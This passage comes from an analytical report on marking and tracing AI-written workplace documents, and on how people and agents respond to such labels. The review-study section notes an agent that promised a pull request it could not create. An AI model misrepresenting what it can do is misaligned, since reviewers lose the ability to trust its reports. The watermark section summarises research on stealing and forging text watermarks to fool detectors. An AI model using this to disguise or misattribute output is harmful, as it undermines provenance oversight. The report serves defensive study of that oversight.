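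The same could happen to office documents if a bug let anyone use the incident agent's signing service. A company can limit the damage by giving each agent its own certificate, so that revoking one does not invalidate the other agents' documents. It should also set its own validators to check for revocation and keep a list of everything signed with each certificate.

### What a valid signature leaves open

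Nikon's signatures were mathematically sound. They proved that a Nikon camera's key had signed the image, and people inferred that the camera had also photographed the scene. Likewise, a signature on the agent's report shows which key signed it, but not that the agent wrote it or that it includes every step.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* found that someone can also replace a C2PA time-stamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. The researchers did so with a test image. If the shop disputes when the company knew the cause of the outage, the date a validator shows is poor evidence unless a log confirms it.

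A signature does not necessarily cover the whole file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. Researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning. Before relying on signed documents, a company should change the author and date in a signed test file's properties and check whether its validator gives a warning. C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

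### Imitated watermarks

An attacker can imitate a watermark without the secret key. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, learned enough from a model's ordinary output to imitate several green-list watermarks. Detectors classified the forged text as watermarked more than 80% of the time, and the model queries cost less than $50 at January 2024 prices. What they learned also made the watermarks easier to remove.

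Later attacks fool detectors more often, but not always with usable text. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one method whose forgeries passed the detector 98% to 100% of the time, and 47% to 64% of the time when the text also had to pass an automatic quality check. The forgery tests in both papers used green-list designs on research systems, so the figures do not transfer directly to the watermarks in Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT.

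Someone might forge a watermark to embarrass an AI company with offensive text that its model never wrote. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forged mark could also help a person evade responsibility for a text.

A provider that holds the watermark key can test for text forged by someone who learned the watermark from samples. Such a forger knows the pattern only in part, so forged text follows it more closely in familiar phrases than in rare ones. This difference is smaller in genuine text. The test becomes very reliable with enough text, but a single chat message is too short, and the test does not help if the key itself leaks.

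Providers have other options:

- They can withhold the model's word probabilities, which the method in Li and colleagues' test needed.
- They can restrict access to the detector, or use several watermarks or keys, as Young and colleagues advise for public detectors. Restricting access is not enough alone, because Jovanović and colleagues' main tests assumed that the attacker had no detector.
- They can let each choice depend on more of the preceding words. This makes imitation harder, but as the earlier calculation showed, editing then destroys the signal faster.

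The simplest way to falsely attribute a statement to a model is to change a few words in a text it generated, for instance from "nobody has confirmed this cause" to "Mara has confirmed this cause". Most of the watermark survives, so a detector still attributes the text to the model. *DualGuard* (2025) combines two watermarks to detect and trace harmful additions of this kind. A company that finds a watermark in a disputed text should compare the text with the version in its own log, because a watermark cannot show which words someone changed.

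### What an unmarked document tells a reader

Most readers will never face a forgery, but they will constantly see documents with no mark. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents and AI wrote 40% of them. Coverage is 70%, and 1% of the human documents have an AI mark by mistake:

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as AI | 280 | 6 |
| Unmarked | 120 | 594 |

Of the 714 unmarked documents, 120 are AI-written, so an unmarked document still has about a 17% chance of coming from an AI. If coverage rises to 95%, only 20 of 614 unmarked documents are AI-written, or about 3%. The general formula is Bayes' theorem, which Schnell uses for the opposite case of a detector's flag:

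```text
P(AI | no mark) = s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]
```

Here s is the share of AI-written documents, c is the coverage and f is the share of human documents with a false mark.

If a company has measured how much of its AI output is marked, a missing mark is evidence against AI authorship. In the example, it lowers the chance of AI authorship from 40% to 17%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a Content Credential "silent when absent". That is a good rule for files from the internet, where nobody knows how much AI output is marked. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking.

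The result depends heavily on what share of the company's documents AI writes. If AI writes 80% of them and coverage is 95%, 40 of the 238 unmarked documents are AI-written, which is 17% again. A company whose agents write a larger share each year therefore has to raise its coverage to keep the AI-written share of unmarked documents from rising.

About 10% of Linux kernel commits had the trailer marking AI help, but the share of unmarked commits that AI helped with is almost entirely unknown. Assuming that no trailer was false, that share would be about 11% if AI had helped with 20% of all commits, and 78% if it had helped with 80%.

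The calculation assumes that every document is either human or AI-written, although many are mixed, and that the reader looks for the mark and can see it. It also assumes that the 40% share and 70% coverage apply to the kind of document in question, which is the least realistic assumption. Suppose the company's AI agents wrote 280 documents and marked them all, while employees pasted the other 120 from chatbots and marked none. Coverage is still 70%, but an unmarked ticket from an agent's account would be a rare fault, while an unmarked report uploaded by an employee might well be AI-written. People who want to hide their use of AI make this difference larger. A company should therefore estimate coverage separately for each tool and type of document.

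### Testing whether marks survive

There is little public evidence on how well platforms preserve marks. C2PA warns about platforms but gives no measurements. Nemecek and colleagues tested compression, cropping and simulated screenshots, and the image watermark survived well enough for their program to work. But they added the signed credentials after these changes, so the test does not show whether credentials survive them. The Arizona image is a single case. A company cannot learn from this evidence what its own wiki, mail system and PDF exporter do to text.

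It can find out with a test that takes a few days:

1. Collect 100 texts that agents wrote with the company's usual tools and 100 that people wrote without AI. Include short chat messages as well as long reports, and record the true origin of each text in a separate list.
2. Check every text before it goes anywhere. An agent's text without a mark at this point shows a gap in coverage, since there was no mark to lose.
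3. Send a fresh copy of each text along every common route. These include copying all of it, copying one paragraph, exporting it to PDF, forwarding it automatically, clicking "Forward", editing a few sentences and fetching it through an API.
4. Check the copy that arrives, using only the tools its recipient would have. For each mark, note whether it is still there, whether it is valid and whether the recipient can see it.
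5. Count the false marks. Look for human texts with an AI mark, AI texts that name a person as the author and approvals that still appear after someone has changed the text.

Some of the human texts should come from people who have turned AI features off, since that is how developers caught the Copilot error. For each copy, a simple record is enough:

```json
{
  "text": "T-031",
  "true_origin": "incident-agent",
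  "route": "wiki, PDF export, email",
  "visible_label": "present",
  "origin_fields": "lost",
  "content_credential": "never applied",
  "watermark": "no detector available",
  "found_in_log": true
}
```

Results from samples of 100 are only rough estimates. If 90 of 100 marks survive a route, the true survival rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If none of the 100 human texts has a false mark, the true rate of false marks could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 human texts with no false marks.

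Losses also add up along a route. If agents mark 95% of their texts, 90% of the marks survive export and 80% of those survive being emailed, only 68% of the AI texts reach the recipient with a mark. In the example with 40% AI documents, the chance that an unmarked one is AI-written rises from 3% to nearly 18%. The company should test whole routes as well as single steps, and repeat the test after major software updates. It should also keep some signed files and validate them again a year later.

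### Where to keep a second record

Every mark attached to a text can get lost, so the company needs a record elsewhere. In an example from C2PA, someone replaces the signed record on an old video of civil unrest with a new one to pass the video off as recent. A news producer searches a separate repository, finds the original record with its earlier date and rejects the video.

Some coding tools already link the text they generate to a log. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a trailer, `Agent-Logs-Url`, that links each of the agent's commits to the full session log. The link is useful as long as the trailer survives and the reader has access to the log. If someone deletes the trailer, the company needs a way to find the log from the text.

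The best place to record text is the gateway, the server through which the company's agents send requests to other tools, because an agent can't bypass it unless it has another path to those tools. Before passing text on, the gateway should save it along with the agent's name, the person who asked, the time and the destination. Saving only a hash would take less space, but a hash matches only exact copies. With the full text, someone who comes across an unmarked paragraph can search for a distinctive phrase and find the source even after light editing. For text from the company's own agents, searching these records works better than a watermark and needs no detector.

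The log should be on a separate system where agents can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Its administrators should not be the people who run the chat, wiki and ticket tools, because someone who controlled both could alter a text and then change the log to match. To expose later changes to the log, the company can compute a hash of each day's entries and have an outside service time-stamp it.

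Such a log will contain customer data and confidential drafts, so only a few people should be able to read it in full. Other employees could use a search page that returns just the agent's name, the date and a person to contact. The company can also delete prompts and other sensitive inputs sooner than the texts.

The log can't distinguish between agents that share an API key, so each agent first needs its own. The log also omits anything an employee pastes from a private chatbot account. A company can reduce that gap by offering an approved chatbot that runs through the same gateway and is good enough that employees have little reason to use their own.

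## What labels do to human readers

A searchable log helps readers who already doubt a text, but a visible label has to reach readers who don't doubt it yet. Suppose the email to the shop includes the sentence "Our AI agent wrote this message". The shop's manager may trust Mara less, doubt the stated cause of the outage, or ask to see the server logs. A label can affect whether readers trust the sender, believe the content or check the work, and it can affect one of these without affecting the others. A company that wants to keep false causes out of its records needs more checking, so a label that only damages Mara's reputation doesn't help it.

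### Trust in the sender

People tend to trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust across 13 experiments. The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from communication and data analysis to art, and the people who used AI included supervisors, subordinates, professors and analysts.

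Disclosing AI use reduced trust under different wordings, even when participants already knew about the AI use, and whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss among people who liked technology and considered AI accurate, but even they trusted the person less. Staff who work with agents every day may therefore react more mildly than the average participant. Some of the roles studied come from ordinary office life, but an experiment can hardly reproduce colleagues' years of experience with each other's work.

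Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, examined whether the amount of AI text affects how readers rate the author. They recruited 261 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and analyzed 990 evaluations of 18 texts, including an apology letter, a tutorial for new equipment and a report on a policy. An AI had written all the texts. Participants rated the author, and the researchers then told them that an AI had generated or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%. Participants saw the supposedly AI-written or AI-edited sentences highlighted and rated the author again.

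The higher the stated share, the more ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence, likability and the wish for future contact. Trust fell most for personal letters and emails. On a seven-point scale, their ratings fell further than those of descriptive texts such as the tutorial, by about a third of a point per question for trust and half a point for caring. Competence ratings fell less for the personal texts.

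Participants most often commented that the author had used AI appropriately, usually when the stated share of AI was below half. Their most common criticism concerned the author's credibility and expertise. One reader of a factual text wrote that "it's unclear whether the author has actually verified that information".

The experiment resembles a case where a colleague learns afterwards that an agent wrote a message. A label beside the sender's name appears before the reader has formed an opinion, so it may have a different effect. The difference between personal and factual texts is still useful for the email to the shop, which is partly an apology. Mara would do well to write the apology herself and leave the timeline to the agent.

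### Why people hide AI use

The loss of trust gives Mara a reason not to mention the agent. Silence is also risky. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by someone else damages trust more than disclosure does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers trust in a sender by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15. Silence then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. The chance is probably much lower for a paragraph pasted from a private chatbot.

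Voluntary disclosure puts honest people at a disadvantage. If two engineers use the same agent and only one admits it, only that one loses trust. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann note that there is no consensus on whether organizations should make disclosure voluntary or mandatory.

Platform-set marks remove the disadvantage for work done through recognized agents, because both engineers' messages carry the mark. They don't remove the loss of trust, which also occurred when disclosure was mandatory. They may add to it if a colleague sees an automatic tag on a message that Mara presented as her own and concludes that she was hiding something. That would be closer to being exposed than to disclosing her use of the agent. Mara can reduce this risk by mentioning the agent herself.

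Automatic marks also give employees a new reason to avoid approved tools. Someone who doesn't want the mark can switch to a private chatbot, which the company's log doesn't cover. Managers can weaken this incentive by using agents openly and judging work on whether it is correct and properly checked.

### Belief in the content

Labels can make a text seem less accurate, but the effect is small in the best survey experiment. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article about universal basic income to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". On a five-point scale, their average accuracy rating was 0.163 points lower than that of readers who saw no label. This is about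 the same as 16 of every 100 readers lowering their rating by one point and the rest keeping theirs the same.

The label also made people less interested in learning about the policy. It had no significant effect on their support for the policy or on their general concern about misinformation. People who had first read a short explanation of how AI writes articles reacted less to the label.

The experiment took place in mid-2024, when about half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The participants were also reading about a political idea on which many may already have had an opinion. Jonas has no opinion about the cause of an outage before he opens the wiki page, so a label might affect his belief more, but he also knows how agents work, which might make it affect him less. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which labels lowered perceived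 accuracy or quality, and two in which they had no significant effect on credibility or quality.

Labels seem to have even less effect on whether a message changes the reader's opinion. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues titled *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. This fits the finding that the label on the news article did not change support for the policy. An engineer might consider a labeled incident page slightly less reliable but still follow its recommendation to raise the connection limit.

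### Flawed arguments under a human label

When a label lowers average ratings, readers may be doubting good and bad texts alike, so the drop is not necessarily an improvement. Nahar and colleagues therefore tested whether labels affect people's ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. In January 2026, they recruited 505 adults in the United States and gave them a short introduction to logical fallacies. Each participant then rated the logic of 32 news-article comments, half of which contained a fallacy.

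Four groups each saw a single label on all the comments, identifying the author as a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. All five groups saw comments from the same pool, which people had written with AI assistance. The table shows the average ratings on five-point scales.

| Label | Logic of the flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
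|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments received similar ratings in all five groups, about 3.8 on average. Participants rated them only about half a point higher than flawed comments with a human label, compared with about 1.3 points higher with an AI label and 1.4 without a label. The groups that read "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the other groups, which suggests that they examined the comments less carefully.

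People were no more critical with the AI label than with no label. When a label presented a human as the main author, they trusted the commenter more and were more lenient towards bad reasoning. If a company marks its agents' text as AI-written, people will not necessarily read it more carefully, but they might read other pages less carefully if those are labeled "written by a human".

The wording of mixed labels also affected the ratings. Participants understood "human with AI assistance" as a person's ideas polished by an AI, and "AI with human assistance" as an AI's ideas refined by a person. The ratings for these two labels, 3.37 and 2.59, differed nearly as much as those for the pure human and AI labels. A label that acknowledges mixed authorship, as critics of yes/no labels want, can also make a flawed argument more credible by associating it with a person.

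Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings of the logic were comparatively stable, with no significant difference between any two labels after statistical correction. The models still made mistakes, but they were more lenient than people towards appeals to nature and tradition and less lenient towards hasty generalizations and false dilemmas. Newer models have since replaced all three.

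The study's anonymous news comments differ from office writing, and half of them contained a fallacy, a higher share than in incident reports. The participants were also told to judge the logic, an instruction that a busy colleague doesn't have. But hasty generalizations do occur at work, for instance when an agent finds connection errors in one server's log and concludes that the whole service ran out of connections.

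### What readers assume about unlabeled text

Most readers seem to assume that a person wrote a text unless something suggests otherwise. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 214 regular LinkedIn users. Each read one human-written post and three that an AI had rewritten, all without labels. The AI versions scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, which was not a significant difference.

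The participants then had to guess which posts an AI had altered. They correctly identified 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the altered ones. They judged altered posts to be human about as often as AI-altered (275 and 276 times), but judged human posts to be human three times as often as AI-altered (144 and 48 times).

One of the prompts told the AI to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers rated these posts 0.233 points higher for trustworthiness than posts that the AI had only refined, although the author had neither supplied nor checked the new idea. An agent that turns Mara's notes into an incident report could similarly add a plausible cause, which might make the report seem more trustworthy.

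In another experiment, readers trusted people more when an AI had helped with their writing, as long as nobody mentioned the AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain wrote paragraphs about political questions, both on their own and with AI. They could edit the AI's version but did so only 23% of the time. Another 802 people then played a game in which they had 20 pence and decided how much to entrust to a paragraph's writer. On average, they entrusted 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

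The difference was greatest, at 2.49 pence, for paragraphs where the AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer, compared with 0.58 pence where it had changed little. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs also shifted opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale. One plausible reason is that AI assistance made writers appear more confident and their text much more informative.

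Some of this trust is unearned, because readers credit the writer with confidence and knowledge that came from the model. The same can happen with any message that an agent sends under Mara's name. A colleague may take its precise, confident tone as evidence that she understands the outage. However, political opinions differ from incident reports, and people may edit more carefully when their job depends on the result.

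*Label Over Logic?* doesn't fit this pattern, because participants judged unlabeled comments as strictly as AI-labeled ones and trusted unlabeled commenters least of all. The setting may explain this, since anonymous news comments invite suspicion, while a professional post with a clear purpose may not. The participants had also been looking for fallacies from the start. When workplace text comes from a named colleague, readers seem more likely to assume a human wrote it than to be suspicious.

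None of these experiments tests what happens when labeled and unlabeled texts appear together, as they would in a chat channel. Readers might then assume that a person wrote anything without a label. In the earlier example of a company with 70% coverage, that assumption would be wrong for 17% of unmarked documents. Labels on other messages can also change how people judge a labeled one. Most offices now have a mixture of human and AI writing, and Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 study of Airbnb profiles in which suspected AI authorship lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a similar mixture.

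### When developers know that an AI wrote the code

The most direct evidence on checking comes from a small eye-tracking experiment. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly computer science students, to find and fix errors in three Java programs. GitHub Copilot had written the faulty code. The researchers told 14 participants this beforehand and told the other 14 nothing about the code's origin. Each participant had 20 minutes per program.

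On average, the informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 errors (about seven) and the other group fixed 44.6% (about five). Informed participants also searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher mental workload. The difference in errors fixed was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and a few unusually good participants can strongly affect the average in groups of 14.

Eleven of the 14 participants who weren't told that an AI had written the code did not realize it. This is a good argument for labeling AI-written code, because people can't adjust their search for errors to a source they don't recognize. Several participants said that Copilot made different errors from people, with tidy syntax but odd logic, as in one program where it gave a lion feathers.

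The task was realistic for a developer who has to repair unfamiliar code, but everyone knew they had to look for errors. The experiment therefore suggests that knowing the code's origin helps people who are already checking, but it doesn't show that a label makes anyone start checking. In the outage example, Ines approved the code change after looking only at the test results, and a label might not have changed that.

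*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on approval, with less encouraging results. Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept a proposed code revision, varying the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI as the source. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If this holds in companies, splitting an agent's change into smaller parts may prevent more errors than labeling it.

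Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they considered AI-written. About 61% said they required more evidence for such pull requests. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Respondents were also about twice as likely to pause a review over unclear ownership when the code was AI-written (29% against 15%).

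The respondents are working developers, so the survey is closer to a real workplace than most of the experiments. But they reported their own behavior, and nobody observed it. The questions about human and AI code also appeared side by side, always with the human version first, which may have encouraged people to report a difference.

### How people review AI-written code in practice

Records of actual reviews are more mixed than developers' answers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub. Conversations started by a human reviewer had 11.8% more rounds when the code was written by AI than when it was written by a human. This could reflect closer checking, though the difference is only about a fifth of a comment per conversation (1.97 versus 1.76).

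The count also includes the agent's own replies, so a conversation can add rounds without adding any checking. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked for a separate pull request, and the agent promised one that it could not create. By the end, the reviewer was complaining that the agent should have admitted this before making the offer.

Other measurements in the same data suggest that reviewers treat agents differently. Reviewers asked for an explanation in 17% of their first comments on AI-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code. On AI-written code, they more often gave an instruction without asking a question or pointing out a weakness. They may see little point in asking an agent why it did something. In the outage example, however, asking for evidence of the cause would have exposed the problem.

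The study is observational, so the mark or the agent's account name did not necessarily cause these differences. AI-written changes may be larger or cover other kinds of work. The two groups also differ greatly in size, with 6,519 conversations about AI-written code and 116,874 about human-written code. Some conversations in the second group probably concerned code that agents wrote under a developer's account. The study also misses pull requests that someone approved without a comment, because they produced no conversation.

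*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only agents had reviewed another 23%, and the remaining 16% had some visible human participation. In that 16%, more than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than assessments of the code. Someone, such as the developer who started the agent, may have read the code with no recorded review without leaving a trace.

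*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public AI repositories of 224 organizations. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for most of it. Among people who run agents on a large scale, the review rate was below 30% in the full set of repositories.

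If developers skip reviews because they distrust or overtrust AI, a better label might help. If they skip them because one person's agents produce more code than colleagues can read, the company needs to limit open pull requests or add reviewers. The second explanation fits the organizations' records better, but those records cannot rule out the first.

### Whether frequent labels still work

When agents write most of the messages in a channel, readers may stop noticing the labels, but there is little evidence on this label fatigue. In *Label Over Logic?*, participants saw the same label 32 times within half an hour, and the order of the comments made no significant difference to the results. This suggests that a label's effect can last through one session, but it is weak evidence about a label that people see fifty times a day for a year.

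It is also unclear whether the loss of trust after disclosure will fade. Schilke and Reimann think AI use may seem less suspicious as it becomes more common and reliable. The weaker reaction among British readers who had just read about AI supports this possibility. If trust recovers because people get used to AI, labels will do less harm to senders, but they will also be less useful if people stop checking.

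Making a warning more intrusive does not reliably make it more effective. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up about how AI changes the impression a text makes, once before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often they edited the paragraph or preferred it, because a general statement about AI gave them little to act on. Fatigue cannot be the reason, since these writers were seeing the warning for the first time.

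A label that appears on almost everything does little to help readers decide what to check. Suppose a company has 1,000 wiki pages, an agent wrote 800 of them, and 60 contain an important claim that nobody has confirmed. If each check takes five minutes, a reader who checks every page labeled "AI generated" would need about 67 hours. Marking only the 60 unconfirmed claims would reduce this to five hours, and the marks would stand out because they are rare.

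The company can still record the AI's involvement on all 800 pages, where software and auditors can find it. It should reserve the prominent warning for cases where the reader has something specific to do.

### Testing labels inside a company

None of these experiments labeled real messages between colleagues and then recorded what the colleagues did. Most used strangers, short texts and a single session. Their results can help a company choose which labels to try, but the company has to find out for itself whether a label leads its staff to check more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that software teams measure reviewers' behavior and repairs, not just the share of changes that carry a label.

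A company can do this with two versions of the label on its agents' wiki pages. It randomly assigns each employee to one version for several weeks and measures the three outcomes separately:

- For trust, a short survey asks how much employees rely on the colleague who requested the page.
- For belief, it asks them to estimate how likely the stated cause is to be correct.
- For checking, the wiki counts how many employees open the linked evidence, correct the page or contact the person named on it.

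The third measurement needs a fairly large company. If 10% of employees open the evidence with one label and 15% with the other, a test would need nearly 700 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeated visits by the same person don't count as extra people.

A smaller company can instead give employees old incident reports with known errors, randomly vary the labels and count how many of the errors the employees find. Most of the reports should be correct, as in normal work, and the instructions should not mention errors. The company also needs to count false alarms, because a label that makes people reject correct reports is no improvement. Repeating the exercise after six months would show whether the label has lost its effect.

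### Wording that the evidence supports

The experiments are better at showing which labels to avoid than which one to use. The table applies their results to six possible labels.

| Label | Relevant evidence | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| "AI generated" | Slightly lowered perceived accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiment | When nothing more specific is known |
| "70% AI generated" | Trust fell as the stated share rose in Nakano and colleagues' experiment | Avoid, because the number doesn't show what anyone checked |
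| "Written by a human" | Made readers more lenient towards flawed arguments in Nahar and colleagues' experiment | Avoid as a sign of quality |
| "Written by Mara with AI assistance" | Had almost the same effect on flawed arguments as the human label | Only if the ideas are Mara's |
| "Written by AI with human assistance" | Readers judged flawed arguments almost as strictly as with the AI label | Replace "assistance" with what the person did |
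| Names the agent, the evidence, the open question and a contact | Close to what reviewers say they need, but not tested in these experiments | Best candidate for a trial |

The last suggestion draws on *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which appears to use the same survey of 239 practitioners. Respondents were willing to review an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence that it worked and a person who would remain responsible for it. A label or the text beside it can state all of these.

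For the incident page, the label could read: "Written by incident-agent from the server logs. Nobody has confirmed the cause. Contact: Mara." The label should be at the top, so that Jonas sees it before he accepts the explanation. The words "server logs" should link to the relevant entries. In a chat message, "AI draft, cause unconfirmed" with the same link would be enough.

If Mara checks the cause, the label should change to a precise statement such as "Mara checked the cause against the server logs on 13 November". "Reviewed by Mara" is less precise, because it could also mean that she corrected the spelling. A person's name can make readers less critical, so it should appear next to a check only if that person did it. The statement should disappear when someone changes the part that she checked.

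## How downstream agents should read the marks

A clear label at the top of the incident page can stop Jonas from treating the cause of the outage as settled, but the second agent needs more than a warning sentence. It finds the wiki page and the ticket, raises the connection limit again, and saves a report giving the same cause for the new slowdown. The next search will return three documents that agree, although all three rest on the first agent's unconfirmed inference.

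In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) call it false corroboration when an agent treats several records from a single source as independent. The problem can grow without any agent making a new mistake, because each time an agent relies on a claim and writes it down again, the evidence for that claim looks stronger.

### Copies that count as confirmations

Language models are easily misled in this way. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, in news reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The models could not know the answers, so the reports were their main evidence. One version of the test included a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

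| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note reliably, but it still accepted 36% of the claims when the note described differently worded reports as rewrites of one story. All four models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

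Agents rarely copy text exactly, and rewording can hide a shared origin. Metales and colleagues' copy detector, which compares the wording of articles, found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three AI models had rewritten. A company therefore can't count on finding shared origins later by comparing texts, and has to record them when an agent writes.

Software that can identify which reports belong together can show the model only one from each group. In a test with 15,084 real articles carrying inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of false claims without this filtering, but only 9% for copies and 14% for AI rewrites with it. The filtering also reduced the share of true claims the model accepted by 2.4 percentage points.

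Telling a model to ignore repetition works less well. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts from a government body and a social media user. The models favored the government's version until the user's version appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. Telling the models not to let repetition influence their answers weakened the effect but usually did not restore their preference for the government's version.

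Having a second agent review the first one's conclusion may not help if both read the same pages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents that shared a news feed accepted rumors more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge with access to the original material.

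### Whether search favors AI-written text

An agent can weigh only the documents its search returns, and some search systems rank AI-written text higher than human text with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems that search by meaning instead of exact words, using 14 datasets that paired each human passage with an AI version. Five systems, trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages, favored the AI versions in nearly every test. The other eight showed no consistent preference.

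The preference comes from training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested the retrieval system Contriever before and after training on a standard set of search examples. Before this training, on a set of scientific claims, it ranked the right human passage at the top for 27.7% of queries and the right AI passage at the top for 22.7%. Afterward, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

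It is less clear what the systems learn. Huang and colleagues suggest surface features such as fluency, because both AI text and the passages marked as relevant in the training data tend to use more predictable wording. But predictability was only weakly related to the rankings in their own data, and Xion and Nejdl found little support for this explanation. A company can still test its own search by having an AI rewrite 100 human pages without changing their meaning, adding the new versions to a test copy of the index and counting how often the human and AI versions each come first.

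AI text can also dominate search results because it suits the query better. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, gradually added AI-written articles to the web pages available for 1,000 questions. When 67% of the documents were AI-written, they filled about 80% of the top ten places, even in an ordinary keyword search. The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. The AI articles combined several of the original pages, used carefully chosen search terms and were correct more often than the originals, so their high ranking may have been justified. But the answers then depend on fewer independent sources, which stable accuracy can hide.

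Models may then give extra weight to their own earlier work. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, had models answer questions from web pages, turned some answers into articles and put those among the sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. It cited its own articles disproportionately often, even after the researchers accounted for quality. The study's questions, such as who the best video streamers are, had many reasonable answers, so the result may not carry over to questions like what caused an outage. Still, a company whose agents all use one model and read each other's pages creates similar conditions.

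### How models react to origin labels

Telling a model which documents an AI wrote can distort its judgment of them. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 13 models to choose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of the same style exercises. The models chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% when the labels were swapped and the AI passage was labeled as human. People shifted in the same direction but by less, from 47.8% with correct labels to 61.5% with swapped labels.

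Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports 192,000 ratings in which four models scored their agreement with statements on political and health topics. Average agreement was above 90% when the models saw no source, and generally above 85% when they were told they had written the statements themselves. A human author's nationality sometimes mattered more. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 24% when the supposed author was "a person from China".

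*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports a late-October test of three recent models on four documents that Popov had written without AI. The models rated the writing from 0 to 10, and only the file name changed, for example from `Document_from_Sergey.md` to `Document_from_ChatGPT.md`. Compared with a neutral or human name, an AI name lowered the average rating by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

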